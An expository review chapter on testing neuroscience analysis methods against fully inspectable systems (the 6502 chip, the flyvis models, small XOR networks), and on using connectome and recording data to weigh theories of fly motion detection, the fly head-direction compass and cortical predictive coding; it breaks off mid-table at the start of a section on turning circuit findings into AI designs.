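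## Trying the methods on systems that can be fully inspected

Neuroscientists usually can't check whether a method gives the right answer, because nobody knows how most brain circuits work. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes this problem as circular, because researchers can't test their methods without the right data and can't tell which data are worth collecting without tested methods. One way out is to try the methods on a system they already understand.

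### A chip that runs video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. This map was good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike.

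Engineers know how the chip works at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. The question was whether neuroscience's methods would uncover any of this.

The wiring analysis covered a region containing three registers. A program sorted the transistors there into types by their connections, much as Matsliah and colleagues sorted the neurons of the fly's optic lobe. One type stored data between ticks of the chip's clock, two mostly swapped high and low signals, and another controlled data flow to and from the registers. These groups were meaningful, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal that the chip follows instructions.

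To simulate lesions, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and only one game for 186. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, and presumably some games don't need that job while they are starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because no transistor is specialised for a game.

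A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. None of the five published examples has a direct role in setting that brightness. Their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. A neuron that responds to red could similarly be mistaken for one that responds to ripeness.

The correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost no correlation, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Some researchers hope the same pattern in neurons will reveal how they interact, but in the chip it came from very simple interactions. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of its calculations.

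Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units as a few shared patterns. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns closely matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them explains little about how the chip gets from an instruction to a result. The patterns would also have been harder to identify without the list of known signals.

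### Was the test fair?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some neuroscientists loved the study and others thought it attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and change as they learn. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware".

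Jonas and Kording accept that chips and brains are very different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it. This is a good reply for the tuning and correlation analyses, but a weaker one for the lesions, because the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory and nobody could find them by damaging the chip. Looking for feeding neurons in an animal makes more sense than looking for Donkey Kong transistors, because neurons can be specialised for a behaviour. The fly's motor neuron MN9, for example, helps extend the proboscis.

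The games were also poor behaviours to study. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started them up. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation, such as addition, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do only one thing.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that better experiments were possible. A researcher could apply voltages to one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then to a handful at a time to identify the logic gates, and then to larger parts such as the adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might lead to the engineer's description. Jonas and Kording similarly say that neuroscientists could understand the chip, but not with their current approaches. Benster admits that the step-by-step plan would be harder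 to carry out in a brain, because nobody knows what the larger parts are or whether they form a neat hierarchy.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried another improvement: damaging several parts at once. They evolved a small artificial network to play Space Invaders, which scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. They ranked its neurons by Shapley value, which is the average damage done by removing a neuron, across many different orders of removing them all.

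The two redundant neurons in the previous section show why this helps. Removing A first does no damage, but removing it after B causes complete failure, which counts as a damage of 1. A's average damage over the two orders is therefore 0.5, and so is B's. Removing each neuron only from the intact circuit would give both a score of 0.

Removing neuron 0 from the Space Invaders network did almost no damage, even though that neuron had the highest Shapley value. Yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace much of the network's performance to neurons that inhibit themselves and each other, so the self-connection probably inhibited neuron 0. That would explain why the network performed worse with neuron 0 uninhibited than with it removed.

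### Removing every kind of connection from flyvis

An artificial neural network may be a better test system than a chip. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that its units combine many inputs, roughly as neurons do, and that researchers can still record and alter every unit. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because a researcher who already knows the answer may be guided by it and mistakenly conclude that the method found it. With a trained network, the researcher has to test each explanation with further experiments.

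In October 2026 Aashish Dhawan published such a test in *FlyHack*, using flyvis, the family of 50 models of the fly's motion vision. Each model has 604 classes of connection, one for each pair of connected cell types. In ten of the models, Dhawan removed each class in turn and measured how much the model's estimate of motion changed. He used these measurements as the right answers for testing attribution, a method that takes little computation and estimates the effect of each connection without removing it. Researchers who study large language models often rely on attribution because those models have too many connections to remove one by one.

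A simplified version of the calculation is:

estimated effect of cutting a connection = slope × current

The slope is the change in output per unit change in the current through the connection. Suppose the current is 4, and raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. The slope is 2, so cutting the connection should lower the output by 8. One calculation gives the slopes for all the connections, but the estimate will be wrong if the change in output is not proportional to the change in current.

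There is also more than one way to remove a connection. Instead of cutting it, a researcher can replace its current with the average measured while the model watches other films. The next neuron then gets its usual amount of input but loses any information about the present film. The estimate becomes:

estimated effect of replacing the current = slope × (current − average current)

If the average current is also 4, this estimate is 0, although the estimate for cutting the same connection was 8.

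Dhawan compared both kinds of estimate with the true effects of replacing the current. The estimates designed for cutting had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects, while those designed for replacement had one of 0.872, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. About 10 of the top 20 connections chosen by the estimates designed for cutting were in the true top 20, compared with 13 for those designed for replacement.

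Even the true effects did not provide an explanation. When Dhawan cut all but the connections with the largest effects, a typical model needed 320 of its 604 classes to respond normally to at least six of eight test films. Another search seemed to find much smaller circuits, typically of four or five classes, but only 3 of the 16 contained any route from the eye to the output. In that search, Dhawan had replaced the missing currents with averages from the same film, and those averages contained information about the motion.

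### Fifty models, different circuits

Results from one flyvis model often did not hold for another. Dhawan predicted that silencing the output of T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, would ruin motion detection in every model. After silencing, 40 of the 50 models responded normally to at most two of the eight films, but eight models still responded normally to three or four films, and two models did so to six. Some of the damage may have occurred simply because the decoder that produces the final estimate reads directly from T4 and T5.

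Dhawan also searched for small sets of cell types that would keep the T4 and T5 cells' tuning close to what it was in the full model. The search succeeded in only 25 models. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 sets, but Mi4 was in 17 and Mi9 in 16. Keeping only the pathways that anatomists associate with motion detection worked in just 4 of the 50 models. A researcher who studied only one model could have confidently reached a conclusion that most of the others contradicted.

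Dhawan had first tested whether the flyvis models reproduce illusions that flies see. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step and seems to move backwards. Depending on the speed and the width of the stripes, up to 46 of the 50 models also got the direction backwards. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task made the same error under some conditions, so the fly's wiring may not be the cause. With one combination of speed and width, all ten of the small and medium-sized convolutional networks made the error, compared with 37 of the 50 flyvis models.

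Neither kind of network reproduced another illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of gradual shading. The ordinary networks show that a network can have the reverse-phi illusion without flyvis's wiring. But they also differ from flyvis in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show what the wiring contributes.

### Many explanations for one small network

The flyvis models had different parameters, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that even a single trained network can have many circuit explanations. One of their networks had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It had learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

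They first looked for parts of the network that still followed the rule perfectly when everything else was removed, and found 85. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activity. They did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation, so these figures exclude the ambiguity between AND and OR described earlier. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since a working circuit may still work with an unnecessary neuron added.

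Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers looked for neurons that might carry out the steps of a given algorithm, gave those neurons the activity they would have had with a different input, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. They tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Between them, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways, so intervening on the neurons did not single out one explanation either.

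Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number found by the first approach from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to follow several rules at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four rules.

These networks are tiny, but the problem also seems to affect language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, two ways of removing the same neurons led to completely different conclusions, a more extreme case of the mismatch that Dhawan found in flyvis.

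Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That seems reasonable for an engineer with a working tool, but it is less satisfying for a neuroscientist who wants to know which steps a brain actually follows.

### From test systems to brains

A method's failure on a test system counts against it only if the system meets the method's assumptions. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which a unit's tuning was a poor guide to its importance, and tuning was similarly misleading in the chip. Because artificial networks and chips are so different, the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to chips. But tuning can be a good guide in a particular brain area, such as the one where stimulating direction-tuned neurons changed what monkeys reported seeing.

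A method that works on a test system may still fail on a real brain. Attribution worked well in flyvis when Dhawan matched it to the intervention, but flyvis has no neuropeptides, and the rest of the model does not adjust after losing a connection. In the zebra finches whose Nif was destroyed, by contrast, the song area HVC recovered within days, so the effect the researchers found depended on how long after the damage they measured it.

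It is also unclear whether brain circuits have as many possible explanations as the XOR network. The artificial networks had fewer explanations when they did more than one job, and more when they were larger. Most brain circuits probably do more than one job, but they are also far larger than those networks. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a brain, or even in flyvis.

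## Using circuit data to decide between rival theories

Researchers can test a few rival theories of a brain circuit against each other if the theories predict different results. They have done this for two fruit fly circuits, one that detects motion and one that tracks which way the fly is heading. They are trying to do the same for a theory called predictive coding in the mammalian cortex, with less success so far.

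### Two theories of motion detection

A light-sensing cell responds the same way to a bar moving left and a bar moving right. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019) explain in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* that a circuit can recover the direction only if it compares at least two points in the scene, delays one signal more than the other, and combines the two nonlinearly.

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way to do this in 1956, after studying which way beetles turned when the scene around them moved. For two neighbouring points, A and B, their detector's output is:

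R = A(t − d)B(t) − A(t)B(t − d)

A(t) is the signal from point A at time t, and d is the delay. The first product is large when something passes A then B, and the second when it passes B then A.

Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different detector in 1965 to explain their recordings from rabbit retinas. In their version, a delayed signal from B vetoes the response to A. If every signal is either 0 or 1, the output is:

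R = A(t)[1 − B(t − d)]

Suppose a spot of light takes 50 milliseconds to move between points A and B, and the delay is also 50 milliseconds. When the spot moves from A to B, the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector gives 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 as the spot reaches B. When the spot moves from B to A, the detector gives 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. The Barlow-Levick detector gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 as the spot leaves A for B. If the spot comes from B, the veto arrives as the spot reaches A, and the output is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

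The negative number may not distinguish the theories, because a fly could calculate the first product in one neuron and do the subtraction later. That neuron would respond to the moving spot exactly as a Barlow-Levick detector does. An experimenter can tell the theories apart by also flashing each point separately.

| Stimulus | First product of Hassenstein-Reichardt | Barlow-Levick |
|---|---|---|
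| Flash at A only | 0 | 1 |
| Flash at B only | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the separate flashes** | **0** | **1** |
| A, then B | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |

The first detector responds to motion in the preferred direction more strongly than the sum of its responses to the separate flashes, while the second responds to motion in the opposite direction less strongly than that sum. The theories therefore differ on whether the neuron amplifies its response to one direction or suppresses its response to the other.

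### Finding the neurons

Anatomists drew the T4 and T5 cells in 1915, but for most of the next century the cells were too small to record from. Genetic tools later let researchers make a single cell type glow when active, or block its output. Borst and colleagues describe how blocking T4 removed flies' turning responses to moving bright edges, and blocking T5 removed their responses to moving dark ones. Since the cells that supply T4 and T5 have no preferred direction, the comparison between points must happen in T4 and T5.

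Hassenstein and Reichardt's subtraction happens one step after T4 and T5. These cells excite large neurons that collect motion signals from much of the scene. They also excite inhibitory cells, called LPi cells, which connect to the large neurons that prefer the opposite direction. When researchers blocked some of the LPi cells, the large neurons still responded to motion in their preferred direction, but motion in the opposite direction no longer inhibited them. It was still unclear whether T4 and T5 use a product or a veto.

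### What the wiring of T4 could and could not decide

The first detailed map of T4's inputs, published in 2013, seemed to show the two signals that the theories require. T4's main inputs come from cells called Mi1 and Tm3. The researchers calculated that these cells respond to slightly different points in the visual field, and that the offset lined up with T4's preferred direction in about 70% of cases.

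But Mi1 and Tm3 fitted neither theory. Recordings showed that Mi1's response peaks about 15 milliseconds after Tm3's, which is the wrong order for a Hassenstein-Reichardt detector. The order suits a Barlow-Levick detector, but that detector needs one of the cells to inhibit T4, and both appear to excite it. The time difference also seemed too short, since T4 responds best to patterns that repeat about once a second.

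Most of the same team then mapped the circuit again with a better microscope. In *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (2017), Takemura, Nern and colleagues found that each T4 cell receives more than 200 synapses, almost all from eight cell types. The earlier map had covered only one column of the visual system thoroughly, so it missed most of the inputs at the edges of T4's branches. It showed only four synapses from Mi4 and six from Mi9, two cell types that supply about a fifth of T4's input in the new map.

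The missing inputs came from different places in the scene:

| When motion in the preferred direction reaches the input | Cells | Transmitter | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | Mi9 | glutamate | delayed signal in the product, if Mi9 excites T4 |
| next | Mi1, Tm3 | acetylcholine | undelayed signal in either theory |
| last | Mi4, C3, CT1 | GABA | veto |

The wiring therefore contained candidates for both detectors. It could not show whether Mi9's glutamate excites or inhibits T4, how long each signal takes, or how T4 combines them.

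Takemura and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the old claim of an offset between Mi1 and Tm3 with the new map, because many Tm3 cells extended beyond the imaged block and one was only an estimated 42% complete. The reviewers of *The comprehensive connectome* called the conflict with the 2013 map the biggest problem with the work.

Still, the maps were very useful. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* credits them with launching a decade of experiments, because researchers could use them to decide which cells to record and what to look for. Without them, few people would have had a reason to test whether Mi9 helps detect motion.

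### What recordings added

The first experiments to distinguish between the theories supported both. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, used a telescope to flash light onto single columns of the fly's visual system while recording from T4 cells. One flash amplified the response to the next on the side of the receptive field that motion in the cell's preferred direction reaches first, and suppressed it on the other side. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* reports the same arrangement in every subtype of T4 and T5.

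These recordings measured how brightly the cells glowed, which depends on calcium. Calcium can rise more steeply than voltage, so ordinary addition of voltages can look like amplification. For example, suppose the glow is the square of the voltage. Two flashes that each raise the voltage by 5 would each produce a glow of 25 when shown separately, or 50 in total. If the flashes were shown together and their effects on the voltage added up to 10, the glow would be 100.

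A team at the Janelia Research Campus therefore measured T4's voltage directly, with a fine glass electrode attached to each cell. They recorded from 17 cells while flashing narrow bars at different positions, and found fast excitation on the side that motion in the cell's preferred direction reaches first, and slower inhibition on the other side. In a smaller test with pairs of flashes, they saw no amplification for motion in the preferred direction, but motion in the opposite direction suppressed the response.

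They also added T4's responses to stationary flashes in the order a moving bar would produce them. The sum alone reproduced about half of T4's preference for one direction. Neither classical detector would do this, because both need a nonlinear step to prefer any direction. The order matters even in a simple sum because T4's inhibition is slow, as explained earlier for the T4c cells.

To explain the other half, the team simulated a T4 cell with its shape taken from a connectome. They fitted the simulation only to the responses to stationary flashes, and it accurately predicted the responses to moving bars. When they removed inhibition, the simulated cell no longer had a preferred direction. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (Gruntman, Romani and Reiser, 2019) found the same pattern in T5, with suppression and no amplification.

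This seemed to favour something close to Barlow and Levick's theory, but Mi9's role remained unclear. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded the voltages of T4 and its five main column-by-column inputs. They found that Mi9 is active in the dark and falls silent when light reaches it. Applying glutamate to T4 opened channels that let current leak out of the cell, which weakens the effect of any excitation.

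A simplified version of their model shows how this can work like multiplication:

response in millivolts = 50 × E / (1 + E + I)

E is the excitation from Mi1 and Tm3, I is the inhibition from Mi9, and the 1 is the cell's ordinary leak. The numbers here are invented.

| | No excitation (E = 0) | Excitation (E = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mi9 active (I = 3)** | 0 | 10 |
| **Mi9 silent (I = 0)** | 0 | 25 |

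Silencing Mi9 alone has no effect and excitation alone produces 10 millivolts, but the two together produce 25 millivolts. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction combines them by silencing Mi9 just before activating Mi1 and Tm3.

Groschner and colleagues looked for this effect in living flies by measuring T4's electrical resistance, which rises when fewer channels are open. Just before T4 responded to a bright edge moving in its preferred direction, its resistance rose by about 47%. It did not rise when the edge moved in the opposite direction or when the edge was dark.

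They then genetically reduced the number of glutamate receptors in T4. Normally, T4's response falls to 73% of its maximum when an edge moves 60 degrees away from the preferred direction. In the altered cells it fell only to 90%, so the cells were less selective. For behavioural tests, the researchers reduced the receptor in both T4 and T5. The flies turned too strongly when they saw moving bright edges, though not dark ones, and could no longer keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

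### The verdict on motion detection

Neither theory describes T4 completely. Release from Mi9's inhibition acts roughly like the multiplication in Hassenstein and Reichardt's model, and later inhibition acts roughly like the veto in Barlow and Levick's. The flyvis models also relied mainly on delayed inhibition from Mi4, according to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

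Some of the disagreement remains. The Janelia team found no amplification in T4's voltage, perhaps because it used narrow bars and the other team used wide edges. Even in the later study, Mi9's receptor mainly weakened T4's responses to other directions and did little to strengthen the response to the preferred one, so "amplification" may be a misleading word for its effect. The same release from inhibition cannot explain any amplification in T5, because T5's input on the corresponding side uses acetylcholine, which normally excites.

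Researchers also don't know why T4 needs so many inputs. In earlier experiments, blocking Mi4 or Mi9 did not affect flies' responses to the direction of motion. Borst and colleagues warn that such a result may mean that the block was incomplete, or that the cell isn't needed for the stimulus tested. C3 and CT1 might also compensate for Mi4 when it is blocked. Other cells influence T4 indirectly. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that a cell called C2 suppresses T4's responses to motion in the wrong direction, although C2 has no synapses onto T4.

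Despite these gaps, *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* suggests that fly motion vision may be the closest anyone has come to fully understanding a neural computation. That seems right, because researchers can now explain a change in the fly's steering by a change in one receptor on one cell type.

### What a ring attractor predicts

A bump of activity in the fly's compass neurons, called EPG cells, tracks the fly's heading. These neurons connect to a ring-shaped part of the brain that anatomists divide into 16 wedges.

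According to the ring attractor theory, the circuit produces this bump itself. Each neuron excites its neighbours, which keeps a group of neurons active. The circuit also inhibits neurons all around the ring, which prevents a second group from forming. If the connections are equally strong everywhere, the bump can rest at any point and will stay there until something moves it.

Theorists proposed ring attractors decades ago to explain mammalian neurons that respond to head direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure how those neurons connect. In the fly, researchers could test the theory against at least two alternatives. The bump might simply copy what the fly sees, or the circuit might have a few separate resting states, like a dial that clicks into fixed positions.

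| Test | Copy of the visual scene | A few fixed positions | Ring attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | bump disappears | bump stays | bump stays |
| Show two identical landmarks | two bumps | one bump | one bump |
| Turn slowly | bump slides | bump clicks from one position to the next | bump slides |
| Create a bump artificially, then stop | bump disappears | bump moves to the nearest fixed position | bump stays |

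### Testing the fly's compass

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded the compass neurons of flies that walked on a ball with their heads held still. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list the ring-attractor features these recordings revealed. The bump of activity in these neurons followed a landmark and persisted without one. When the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump locked onto one and occasionally switched to the other. When a landmark moved, the bump either slid or jumped to the new position.

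*A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* gives Seelig and Jayaraman's measurements of the bump's width as about 82 degrees when the fly saw a single bar and 85 degrees when it saw a panorama. If the bump copied the scene, two such different scenes would probably have produced different shapes. The similar widths suggest that the circuit determines the shape.

The bump of activity persists in darkness, so it is not a simple copy of the scene. But the compass neurons could still have been displaying a heading stored elsewhere in the brain. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and their colleagues tested this by using light to activate compass neurons at a chosen place on the ring in flying flies. This created an artificial bump, which replaced the natural one. After the stimulation ended, the circuit kept the new bump and moved it much as it would have moved a natural one.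 This is strong evidence that the compass neurons are part of the circuit that stores the heading. It also supports the idea that neighbouring neurons excite each other while inhibition acts around the whole ring.

The jumps are harder to interpret. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles*, which proposes a model with separate stable states, presents them as a complication for the ring attractor theory. But a ring attractor can also produce a jump. If a strong signal arrives far from the bump, a new bump can grow there while inhibition removes the old one. The bump also sometimes slides, which is harder to explain with the fixed-position theory than jumps are with the ring attractor theory.

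The bump also has to move when the fly turns. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that respond to both the fly's heading and its speed of turning. One set is more active during clockwise turns and the other during anticlockwise turns. The two sets' connections to the compass neurons are shifted in opposite directions along the ring. When one set becomes more active, it excites the compass neurons on one side of the bump, and the bump moves toward them. This explains how the bump can follow a fly's turns in the dark.

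### What the map of the compass added

The ring attractor was already the leading theory when researchers mapped the circuit in detail. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020), by Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues, reports the connections that theorists had predicted for maintaining the bump in darkness, moving it during turns and tying it to visual landmarks. Experiments supported the proposed roles of several cell types. The map also included unexpected features, such as connections between branches that both send and receive signals.

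A later analysis by Liu found that some of the wiring closely matches the theory. Liu worked out each compass neuron's position on the ring from its connections with the neurons that shift the bump. Liu then looked at a separate set of connections, which carry inhibition between compass neurons through cells called Δ7. This inhibition was strongest between neurons on opposite sides of the ring and weakest between neurons close together, as expected in a circuit that allows only one bump.

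That does not prove that Δ7 cells are the main source of inhibition. Chang, Huang and Lo (2023), in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, call the question controversial because other studies point to ring neurons instead. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, found three versions of the circuit that would all produce the observed activity in the compass neurons but would differ in the activity of the inhibitory neurons. Recordings from the inhibitory neurons could help choose between them.

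In *From synapses to dynamics* (2025), Duan, Dong and Fiete tried to build a working model of the fly's compass from its wiring. They kept the measured connections and used training to estimate the missing physiological parameters, with the same values for all neurons of a type, as in flyvis. The model could hold a heading and update it as the fly turned, even though the real wiring is less regular than that of a textbook ring attractor. Because they had to fit those parameters, the result isn't evidence that the wiring alone produces a compass.

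A ring of so few neurons also has to be tuned carefully. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* shows mathematically that a very small network can hold any heading, but is more sensitive to noise and tuning errors than a larger one. This fits with the fragility that Yad and Nabila found in their trained models. The real compass might therefore be only approximately a ring attractor, with some positions slightly more stable than others. There is much better evidence that the circuit maintains a single movable bump than that every position is equally stable.

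### Predictive coding in the cortex

The theories of motion detection and the fly's compass each concern one task, while predictive coding is a theory of what the cortex does in general. According to this theory, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas, and lower areas send back the difference between the prediction and their actual activity.

In its simplest form:

error = input − prediction

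new prediction = old prediction + rate × error

Suppose the input is 10, the prediction is 6 and the rate is 0.5. The error is 4, so the prediction rises to 8. The next error is 2, and the prediction rises to 9. If the input stays the same, the error signal fades. An ordinary feature detector would keep responding as long as the feature was present, unless it became less sensitive over time.

In *Canonical Microcircuits for Predictive Coding* (2012), Bastos, Usrey and colleagues suggested that excitatory cells in the upper layers of the cortex, which send many of the signals that go to higher areas, carry prediction errors. Deeper cells, which send many of the signals back to lower areas, would carry the predictions. The researchers also linked errors to fast brain rhythms and predictions to slower ones.

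Some experiments have found signals that look like prediction errors. In 2012 Georg Keller and his colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor that moved at the speed they ran. When the corridor suddenly stopped while a mouse was running, many neurons in the upper layers of its visual cortex responded. The mouse presumably expected the scene to keep moving, so these neurons could have been signalling that the prediction was wrong.

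Muzzu and Saleem offered a simpler explanation in 2021. They had mice watch stripes that moved at a speed unrelated to the animals' running, and then stopped the stripes. Neurons in the visual cortex still responded strongly, especially if the stripes had the neurons' preferred orientation. Running made the responses larger. The neurons might therefore have been responding to a change in the scene, with running amplifying the response, rather than comparing the scene with a prediction based on running.

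Another kind of experiment separates surprise from change. Researchers get an animal used to the sequence AAAB, so that the final B is a change but is expected. Occasionally they show AAAA instead, in which the last A is surprising but not a change. When Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with mice and monkeys, neurons in lower visual areas responded to the expected B but did not signal the surprising A. Surprise signals appeared mainly in higher areas.

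This result is a serious problem for the idea that errors arise in the lowest areas and travel upwards. A more likely explanation for the responses in the lower areas is adaptation, in which neurons respond less and less to a repeated stimulus and then strongly to a new one. But the experiment tested only one kind of prediction, about the order of images. The lower areas might still predict simpler things, such as how the scene will shift when the animal moves.

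### Can a map choose between theories of the cortex?

In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* (2021), Klinger, Motta and colleagues asked whether wiring alone could distinguish theories of a cortical circuit. They studied the part of the mouse cortex that first receives touch signals from the whiskers. Their method starts with candidate theories and scores how well a connectome supports each one, instead of mapping first and looking for patterns afterwards, as the Max Planck Society's *Wiring diagrams can shed light on how brains operate* explains.

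The researchers chose seven models, including a randomly connected network and one in which activity passes along a chain of groups. They simulated many connectomes from each model and calculated simple statistics, such as how often two neurons connect in both directions. The method then compares these statistics with those of the connectome being tested.

Suppose we simulate 100 connectomes from each of two models, and 60 from model 1 and 15 from model 2 resemble the connectome being tested. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of model 1 is now 60 / (60 + 15) = 80%.

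Klinger and colleagues identified the correct model more than 90% of the time, even with substantial errors in the map. In realistic conditions, mapping a tenth of the connections was enough. But the connectomes they tested were simulated too, so one of the seven models was always correct. In a real brain, all seven might be wrong. If only 4 of 100 connectomes from model 1 resembled the real one, and 1 of 100 from model 2, the calculation would give model 1 a probability of 80%. So a researcher also has to check whether the most probable model fits well. Predictive coding was not one of the seven models, so the study provides no evidence for or against it.

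Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of test in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They used the mouse map from the first section, along with recordings from the same animal, to compare what connected neurons respond to. They trained a computer model to predict each neuron's responses, then used the model to separate the features a neuron prefers from the part of the scene it views.

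Excitatory neurons that preferred similar features were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and areas, including from a higher area back to a lower one. Part of this pattern could come from geometry, since neurons can only connect where their branches meet. In The Transmitter's *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (2026), Michael Reimann explains that the shapes of neurons strongly constrain how they connect. Ding and colleagues allowed for this by comparing connected neurons with others whose branches came close but did not connect. After this comparison, preferring similar features still made neurons more likely to connect, but responding to the same part of the scene did not.

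This result seems to conflict with predictive coding, but it does not rule the theory out. A prediction should cancel the signal it predicts, so one might expect a higher neuron that prefers vertical lines to suppress lower neurons that prefer them, but it tends to excite them. However, signals between cortical areas mostly come from excitatory neurons, which can suppress a distant cell only by exciting an inhibitory neuron near it. The mouse's inhibitory neurons did not carry the glowing protein, so their preferred features could not be measured. The direct connections could also reach cells that store predictions rather than cells that signal errors.

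The result is compatible with many other theories. Ding and colleagues trained simple artificial networks to classify images, and those networks developed the same tendency for similar neurons to connect. Removing these connections damaged performance more than removing random ones, so the pattern may well be useful. But since ordinary classification training also produces it, we can't use it to determine whether the cortex works by predictive coding.

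### Why the fly studies got further

In both fly cases, researchers knew which quantity the circuit had to compute. Direction of motion and heading are each a single angle, which an experimenter can control and compare with a neuron's activity. Researchers testing predictive coding have to guess what the animal expects, so a failed test may only mean they guessed wrong.

The fly theories were also precise enough for circuit data to contradict them. Hassenstein and Reichardt published theirs more than half a century before anyone mapped T4's inputs, so they could not have designed it to fit the map. It specified a delay, a multiplication and a subtraction, and researchers could look for each one. Predictive coding has many versions, which put errors and predictions in different cells, so a result that contradicts one version may not contradict the others. Bastos and colleagues' proposal is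 valuable partly because it is specific enough to test against circuit data.

The maps gave researchers a list of cells to investigate, but were not enough by themselves to decide between the fly theories. T4's wiring was compatible with both theories of motion detection, and the best evidence for the ring attractor came from recordings and stimulation before the detailed map existed. The list was useful because flies have the same cell types in the same arrangement. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* sorts about 53,000 neurons into 732 types, and more than 99% of the types can be recognised from their five strongest connections. It also provides genetic lines that let researchers target many of the types individually.

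As a result, a team can map T4 in one fly, record from it in a second and remove one of its receptors in a third. Researchers studying the mouse cortex can target broad classes of cells, but they can't find the same individual neuron in another mouse. They also can't return to the mapped mouse to silence a neuron that seems to signal errors, because mapping required slicing its brain.

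## Turning circuit findings into AI designs

An engineer who wants a drone to detect motion can ignore most of what researchers know about the fly's T4 cells. The cells need a complicated set of inputs to do something like multiplication, but a computer chip can multiply two numbers directly. The useful part is Hassenstein and Reichardt's rule of delaying the signal from one point and multiplying it by the signal from a neighbouring point.

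To turn a circuit finding into an AI design, someone has to separate the useful part from the biology and make it work in a machine with different hardware and training. They also have to show that the design beats an equally tuned alternative, and that it does so for the reason they claim.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Establish what the circuit does. | Researchers have misunderstood the circuit. |
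| Decide which features to keep. | They keep details that matter only in a living cell, or keep so little that nothing of the circuit remains. |
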